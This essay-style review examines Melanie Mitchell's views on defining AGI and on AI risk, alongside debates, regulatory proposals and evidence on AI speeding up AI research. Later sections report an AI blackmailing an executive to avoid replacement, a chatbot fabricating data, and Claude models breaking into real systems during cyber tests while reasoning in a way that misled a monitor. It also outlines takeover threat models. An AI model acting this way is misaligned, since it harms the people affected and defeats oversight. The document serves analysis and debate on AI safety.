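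Philosophers raised objections in the comments on Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?* (2026). Tim Maudlin recalled an old counterexample, an enormous table that lists a good reply to every possible input. It would behave intelligently without being intelligent, so behaviour can't be the whole definition. Legg and Hutter had already answered that they wouldn't care how such a table worked if it really succeeded across a huge range of environments. Maudlin's other point, about evidence, is harder to dismiss. We know that other people have brains like ours, which properly affects what we infer from their behaviour, but we have to find out how a machine produces its answers.

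Vannacci (2026), in *AI and the human mind*, argues that statistical optimization of token prediction already explains LLMs' behaviour, so there is no need to add intelligence to the explanation. But by the same reasoning, a complete account of neurons would show that people aren't intelligent either. And as the Othello experiments showed, we can know how engineers trained a network without knowing what it learned.

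The *Nature* piece is less convincing on bodies and independent goals. It says that Stephen Hawking communicated almost entirely through text and synthesized speech, and that his physical limitations did not diminish his intelligence. But Hawking had a body and had grown up in one, as another commenter, Will Conner, implied. The piece concedes that LLMs don't form independent goals, and compares them to the Oracle of Delphi, which answered only when asked. An oracle might satisfy Hassabis's definition but would not satisfy OpenAI's, which requires autonomy. The piece also assumes that people have general intelligence and sets aside the view that nobody does. Gopnik holds that view, so the piece doesn't address the strongest version of the biological objection.

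Four months earlier, Hendrycks and colleagues, a group that included the AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio and the prominent sceptic Gary Marcus, had reached the opposite verdict. They define AGI as AI whose mental abilities are at least as broad and strong as those of a well-educated adult. They take their list of abilities from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which summarizes a century of research on human test results and underlies most modern IQ tests. Each of the ten broad abilities counts for 10 percent of the score, and a system needs 100 percent to qualify. The list leaves out physical skills.

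| Ability (maximum 10%) | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | **27%** | **57%** |

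These scores no longer describe the best systems, but the method is still informative about definitions. GPT-5 scored zero for storing new memories because it could not keep learning from experience. Hendrycks and colleagues warn that a system with a total of 90 percent and a zero for memory storage would still have a kind of amnesia, and they recommend reporting the whole profile. The choice of average also matters. GPT-5's 57 percent is an ordinary average, but a geometric average, which multiplies the ten scores and takes the tenth root, would be zero. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) treats general intelligence as adequacy in every domain and compares models under a range of such averages. As in the three-environment example, an uneven set of abilities has no single correct total.

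Tests designed for humans may also work poorly for machines. Legg and Hutter warned in 2007 that a program could earn a respectable IQ score by combining algorithms for typical IQ questions, yet be nearly useless for anything else. Hendrycks and colleagues reduce this risk by specifying tasks rather than a fixed set of questions, and by advising testers to rephrase items. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) observes, however, that they don't state whether a system qualifies as AGI if it performs only when prompted.

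The two groups judged roughly the same generation of models and disagreed mainly about what AGI requires. Chen and colleagues accept uneven abilities because people have them too, while Hendrycks and colleagues require competence in all ten areas. Their disagreement is good evidence for Mitchell's claim that the meaning of AGI is unsettled, and more test results would not resolve it.

When OpenAI released its Astra model in September 2026, the company said AGI might have arrived or be imminent. Agüera y Arcas told Musser that AGI had come years earlier, with the first LLMs, which were general though barely articulate. He treats generality and level of ability as separate. A pocket calculator, for example, is superhuman but narrow. Ben Goertzel, an early champion of AGI, used Astra and found it fast but without a creative spark.

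### Whether to keep the goal

Mitchell ends her essay hoping for a science of intelligence based on general principles. She compares it to astrobiology, which makes predictions about life that nobody has seen. Blili-Hamelin, Graziul and colleagues (2025) say in *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* that the field should give up AGI as its unifying goal. They argue that the shared term creates an illusion of agreement, and that vague goals lead to bad science because no experiment can clearly fail to meet them. They also warn of "generality debt", in which developers rely on a tool's flexibility to put off deciding what it is for. They recommend many specific goals, chosen by a wider range of people.

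They disagree with Mitchell, who expects scientific investigation to settle what AGI means. They compare intelligence to health, a concept that involves both description and judgment about what is desirable, so part of the dispute is about values. They are surely right about the choice between defining AGI by paid work and defining it by all cognitive work, because no experiment could decide it. But once someone has chosen a definition, whether a system meets it is an empirical question, and Hendrycks and colleagues show that researchers can make that question fairly precise.

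The definition also has practical effects, because some governments mention AGI in their strategies. Mitchell told Scientific American that different definitions could change how these policies apply. Pei Wang, a computer scientist at Temple University, thinks no regulation could fit every definition in use. For example, a rule written around OpenAI's definition would not cover a system that matched people at every cognitive task but acted only when asked.

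## What the essays imply about AI risk

In her 2023 *Science* essay, Mitchell writes about the safety of AI in everyday use. Her examples include the Tesla that braked for a billboard, translation software that gets meanings wrong when a lot is at stake (she links to a news story about asylum cases), and medical systems that learn the wrong lesson from their data. She concludes that AI systems need a deeper commonsense understanding of the world to be trustworthy and safe. In the 2024 essay, she discusses existential risk, meaning human extinction or a permanent loss of control over the future, but only to dispute some of the premises behind it. She doesn't estimate its likelihood or tell governments which dangers to deal with first, and neither essay ranks the risks of AI. She gave her views on those questions in a public debate in 2023 and in her later columns and interviews.

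### Paper clips and climate change

The argument Mitchell disputes builds on the optimization view of intelligence, in which a more intelligent system is better at reaching its goals. In the best-known illustration, from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*, people tell a superintelligent AI to make paper clips. It takes control of the Earth's resources and turns everything into paper clips because nobody told it to leave the planet intact. In 2023 the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio gave another example, in which someone asks an AI to fix climate change. It designs a virus that kills much of the human population, because people are the main obstacle to fixing the climate and the instructions didn't make clear what counted as harm.

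The general argument for AI risk doesn't depend on these stories. Bengio, Hinton and colleagues (2023) set it out in *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress*. Developers train AI systems with a reward signal that only roughly captures what they want, so a system may learn to satisfy the signal without doing what they intended. Training also can't cover every situation, so a system that behaved well in training may pursue the wrong goal in a new situation. Whatever that goal is, the system could further it by acquiring money, influencing officials and copying itself to other computers, which would also make it harder to stop. If it is skilled enough, people may lose the ability to intervene.

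They add two ways AI could cause harm without any mistake in training. Someone could deliberately give a system harmful goals, or companies and armies could hand over more and more decisions to AI because human checks are expensive and competitors have dropped them.

Mitchell quotes the philosopher Katja Grace, who finds it "entirely laughable" that anyone would take over the universe as a step towards almost any human goal, and asks why AI goals should be different. One answer is that no person has ever been able to do it, and rulers who could seize a neighbouring country have often done so for ordinary reasons.

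### Knowing what people want

Mitchell replies to the paper clip story that greater intelligence gives people better insight into what others intend and what their own actions will cause, so they can adjust those actions. By this reasoning, a machine intelligent enough to take over the world should also understand that nobody wanted that many paper clips. She adds that people, unlike the imagined machine, don't pursue fixed goals, because their goals develop from innate needs and the society around them.

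This argument works well against stories that depend on an AI misreading an instruction, including Bengio's. A chatbot asked how to make more paper clips does not propose dismantling the planet. But knowing what someone wants doesn't mean wanting it too. A con artist, for example, understands a victim's hopes very well and exploits them.

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, makes a similar point about "common sense", which covers both facts (mice are smaller than elephants) and values (it is bad to murder a friend and take his things). Some sociopaths know what other people consider wrong and don't care. Byrnes expects the same of AI unless researchers make a specific effort to prevent it and find new technical ideas for doing so. Mitchell's argument works only if a machine cares about the effects it foresees, as most people do, and she gives no reason why it would.

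Byrnes's reply shows that an AI can understand what people want without caring about it, but it doesn't show how often this will happen. Developers train LLMs partly on people's ratings of their answers, and that training can draw more on a system's representation of people's intentions when the representation is accurate. Mitchell's observation may therefore be a reason to expect that aligning AI with human wishes will be easier than the paper clip story implies, though developers would still have to do that work.

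### Can AI speed up its own development?

Some researchers expect recursive self-improvement, in which AI improves AI and each improvement makes the next one easier. Mitchell quotes a prediction of machines "thousands or millions of times more intelligent than we are". She doubts that an AI system would have easy access to its own software, since people can't easily re-engineer their brains or genes to become smarter. She writes that people have become more capable collectively by building computers, schools, libraries and the internet.

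The comparison with brains is weak because engineers routinely copy, alter and rerun neural networks, which nobody can do with a brain. An AI system also doesn't need to understand its own parameters to help develop the model that will replace it, since it can write code and run experiments.

The best evidence on whether this is happening comes from METR, an independent organization that evaluates AI systems. Over eleven weeks in 2026, a small METR team examined Anthropic's internal performance data, computing use and staffing, and interviewed about fifteen employees. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimates that the company's models are improving about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025. Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) reports that the team was confident that faster growth in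 the computing power used to train models didn't explain the change. The team tentatively attributed about 80 percent of the acceleration to help from AI.

The estimate is uncertain. Lorica reports a range from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier pace, depending on the benchmark analysis, and only 1.4 times when models from other companies are included. Much of the evidence concerns tasks with clear answers, where Mitchell expects scores to overstate ability. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check the reasoning in full.

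The 80 percent figure has a critic too. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, points out that researchers need computing power to test their ideas, and that a company whose researchers become more productive has a strong reason to give them more of it. He uses a simple model of progress in AI software:

progress ∝ (research labour)^0.55 × (computing power for research)^0.45

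If AI doubled the effective amount of labour and nothing else changed, progress would be about 1.46 times as fast. It would be twice as fast only if the company also doubled its computing power for research. Tadepalli concludes that AI itself accounts for less than half of the acceleration, and that this is a reason for rules limiting the computing power companies use for research. One could reply that AI indirectly caused the rest too, if the company added the computing power because of AI's help.

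METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) writes that a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year if the acceleration compounds. The extrapolation depends mostly on that condition, and one measured speed-up doesn't show that each improvement makes the next one easier. In a companion review of Anthropic's risk report, METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but thought they had plausibly crossed its early warning threshold. In a securities filing in early November 2026, Anthropic said it "may imminently meet" its own threshold for dramatically accelerated progress due to AI. After reading METR's assessment, Cotra thought it had probably done so already.

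The process METR measured involves a whole company of researchers, computers and models, so it looks more like Mitchell's account of collective improvement than like a single machine rewriting itself. But the argument for existential risk has never depended on a single machine. If intelligence grows through tools and institutions, a company that keeps building better research tools can speed up its own work, and her objection is much weaker.

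### The Munk Debate

On June 22, 2023, nine months before the AGI essay, Mitchell and Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, opposed the motion "AI research and development poses an existential threat" in a public debate in Toronto. Bengio and the MIT physicist Max Tegmark defended it. The fullest written summary is Karl von Wendt's *Did Bengio and Tegmark lose a debate about AI x-risk* (2023), though he says he is heavily biased towards Bengio and Tegmark.

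Bengio said he had long thought superhuman AI was far off, but after ChatGPT and GPT-4 he thought it might come in 5 to 20 years. Tegmark argued that nobody should assume such AI would be safe or impossible. LeCun agreed that it was possible but expected engineers to make it docile, just as they fix the faults of other technologies. He considered the risk comparable to that of an asteroid wiping out humanity. Mitchell said that AI would remain below human level for a long time, that the feared scenarios were speculation without scientific support, and that they drew attention away from harms already occurring. She and LeCun were on the same side for incompatible reasons, since he expected the kind of AI that she thought was nowhere in sight.

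Before the debate, 67 percent of the audience supported the motion and 33 percent opposed it, and 92 percent said they might change their minds. The voting system failed at the end of the evening, so the organizers collected the final votes by email. An early count gave 61 to 39, and the published result was 64 to 36. The sceptics won because the rules reward the side that gains support, but Munk Debates (2023) reported that only 3 percent had changed their opinions. Nobody knows how many people answered the email, so the shift could easily be due to who replied.

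Byrnes, who supported the motion, thought the two sides often answered different questions. LeCun argued that there was no threat because people would solve the problem, while his opponents wanted people to acknowledge the threat so that they would solve it. Byrnes compares this to fires in cities, which may look like a minor problem to an outsider because the fire department contains them, but which the fire chief has to think about constantly. All four speakers also drifted into whether LLMs would lead to dangerous AI and how soon it might arrive, though the motion mentioned neither. Byrnes writes that if astronomers found a meteor due to hit the Earth in 2123, nobody would object to calling it an existential threat. The speakers also mixed up whether a danger exists with what governments should do about it.

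Byrnes objected most to Mitchell's claim that extinction risk is a distraction. He argued that one could equally say climate change distracts from obesity. He also thought the claim assumed, without proof, that the risk was negligible. If the probability of extinction were above 10 percent, as he believed, it would deserve attention. His logic is right, but lawmakers have limited time, and Mitchell can reasonably worry about how they spend it. Byrnes shared her doubt that LLMs would lead to human-level AI, but thought no one should be 99 percent sure that such AI was more than thirty years away. AI's progress in mathematics since then supports his caution about long forecasts.

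### Two proposals for governments

Two issues after Mitchell's AGI essay, *Science* also published a policy article that takes loss of control seriously, *Regulating advanced artificial agents* (Cohen, Kolt and colleagues, 2024), whose co-authors include Bengio. It discusses "long-term planning agents", AI systems that pursue a goal over a long period, and focuses on agents that would plan far better than people. An agent trained to maximize its reward has a strong incentive to remove human control if people might at some point withhold the reward. Cohen and colleagues expect tests to miss this tendency in a sufficiently capable agent. They therefore ask governments to forbid developers from building such agents and to strictly control the resources needed to build them. They also propose mandatory reporting.

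Mitchell's doubts about optimization matter most here, because the proposal depends on an argument about what a very capable reward maximizer would do. The argument applies less well if a system's goals are a jumble of habits learned from text, human ratings and many separate tasks.

In *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress*, published in *Science* in May 2024, Bengio and 24 co-authors call for national institutions with technical experts and the authority to act fast. They want regulators to protect whistleblowers, require companies to report incidents, and give outside auditors full access to advanced models from the start of development. They say developers should have to make a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that a system's risks are acceptable, and should be legally liable for harm they could have foreseen. For exceptionally capable systems, they want governments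 to be ready to license development, restrict autonomy and order a halt. They also call on large technology companies and public funders to spend at least a third of their AI research budgets on safety and ethical use.

The requirements would tighten automatically if AI reached certain capabilities and relax if progress slowed. Someone who shares Mitchell's scepticism about forecasts could support this without committing to a date. Bengio and colleagues also reject the choice she presented in Toronto, writing that dealing with present and emerging risks is "not a question of either/or" because both often have similar mechanisms and solutions. Audits and liability would help with ordinary harms too.

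### Lying chatbots and talk of scheming

Mitchell's last *Science* column, *Why AI chatbots lie to us* (July 2025), describes behaviour that people worried about loss of control often cite. It begins with a colleague who asked Claude to collect data from a website and received perfectly formatted data that Claude had made up. It then describes a test in which Anthropic's researchers had models play "Alex", an AI that handles a fictional company's email and has the goal of making American industry more competitive. The emails revealed that an executive planned to replace Alex and was having an affair. By Mitchell's account, the models threatened the executive in nearly all the tests.

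Mitchell finds it hard to believe that AI models have humanlike desires or fear being shut down. She offers a simpler explanation for behavior that suggests they do. Models trained on vast amounts of human writing learn to play whatever role the prompt suggests, and science fiction is full of AIs that attack people to protect themselves. Training on human ratings then teaches the models to please users, because people tend to prefer answers that are friendly and agree with them. A model may therefore invent a result rather than disappoint the user.

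Her explanation is plausible, and it helps people work out which training data and prompts to change to prevent the behaviour. But an AI agent with access to real email would do the same damage whether it wanted to survive or was only playing a character who did. Mitchell appears to accept this. She warns that letting systems act on their own may bring out more such behaviour, and agrees with researchers who say that nobody should develop fully autonomous AI agents. She wants people to control and supervise AI systems at all times. Her position is in some ways broader than the ban Cohen and colleagues proposed, which covers only very capable planners, though her reason is that AI systems are unreliable and theirs is that such planners have an incentive to escape control.

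Joseph Weizenbaum, who wrote ELIZA, worried decades ago that people would treat machines as human, trust them too much and give up control to them in harmful ways. Mitchell returned to this worry in a March 2026 interview. In *Reflections on AI from Melanie Mitchell, thinking human* (Riley, 2026), she complains that well-known figures describe AI systems as sentient, devious and scheming, and that politicians "are kind of believing them and making policy around that".

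Mitchell writes in The Yale Review that lawmakers who think of AI as a tool may regulate its uses as they regulate cars or medical devices. Those who think of it as an agent that could go "rogue" are more likely to limit the computing power used for training or demand strong evidence that a system won't deceive people. She mentions an alternative view of AI as a "normal technology", comparable to the printing press or the internet, whose effects would be large but gradual.

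Metaphors surely influence policy, but the two approaches overlap more than Mitchell's contrast implies. Bengio and colleagues borrow the safety case from aviation and medical devices, where manufacturers must show in advance that their products are safe. That requirement doesn't depend on believing that a product has harmful intentions.

### When models entered real systems

In 2026 Anthropic disclosed four incidents in which Claude models entered outside organizations' systems without permission during cybersecurity tests. In each test, a model was told to attack a fictional target and that it had no internet access, but a configuration error had left it connected. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) described three of the cases in July, and the company initially concluded that the models had mistaken real targets for part of the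 simulation. If so, their error was similar to that of the car that braked for a billboard.

In September Anthropic revised this explanation. Claude Mythos 5 had written repeatedly that it was in a simulation. Researchers showed separate copies of the model the same evidence, piece by piece and without the earlier steps, and those copies were much more likely to recognize that the system was real. So the model could interpret the evidence better than it did in the middle of the task. Anthropic calls this "biased reasoning", a tendency to interpret evidence in ways that justify continuing, and it also found the models reckless. The company admitted that it should not have drawn such strong conclusions about what Claude believed from what Claude wrote, which is much the same caution that Mitchell urges.

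Anthropic also reran parts of the incidents with altered evidence, and the results bear on her claim that insight improves conduct. Claude Opus 4.7 had recognized that its target was a real company but assumed that the exercise allowed the attack. It went ahead much less often when the researchers added clues that nobody had authorized the attack. Mythos 5 acknowledged possible harm more often when they made the simulation less believable, but it mostly continued, stopping only when the evidence was unambiguous.

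Poor judgment of context might make a long, secret plan to seize power less likely to succeed. Anthropic found no sign of such a plan. The models pursued only the task they had been given, did not coordinate with other agents and did not try to hide what they had done. But their poor judgment, combined with expert skill at attacking computers, led to real break-ins. A system with such uneven abilities can be dangerous well before it has general intelligence. Both sides of the debate can claim to have foreseen this. Mitchell warned in 2023 about systems that miss the context of what they see, and Bengio and colleagues warned about systems that pursue the wrong goal in situations their training didn't cover.

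Anthropic believes none of this would have happened if the tests had been cut off from the internet as intended, which is ordinary security engineering. Supervision is harder to fix. One type of monitor, which reads a model's written reasoning after the fact, would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because the talk of a simulation misled it too. Anthropic's pre-release tests hadn't revealed behaviour this serious either. When Anthropic later recreated the situation, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80 percent of the time, and two newer models did so about 30 percent of the time. Anthropic is unsure how well those figures predict behaviour on real systems, because this time the models were right that they were in a simulation.
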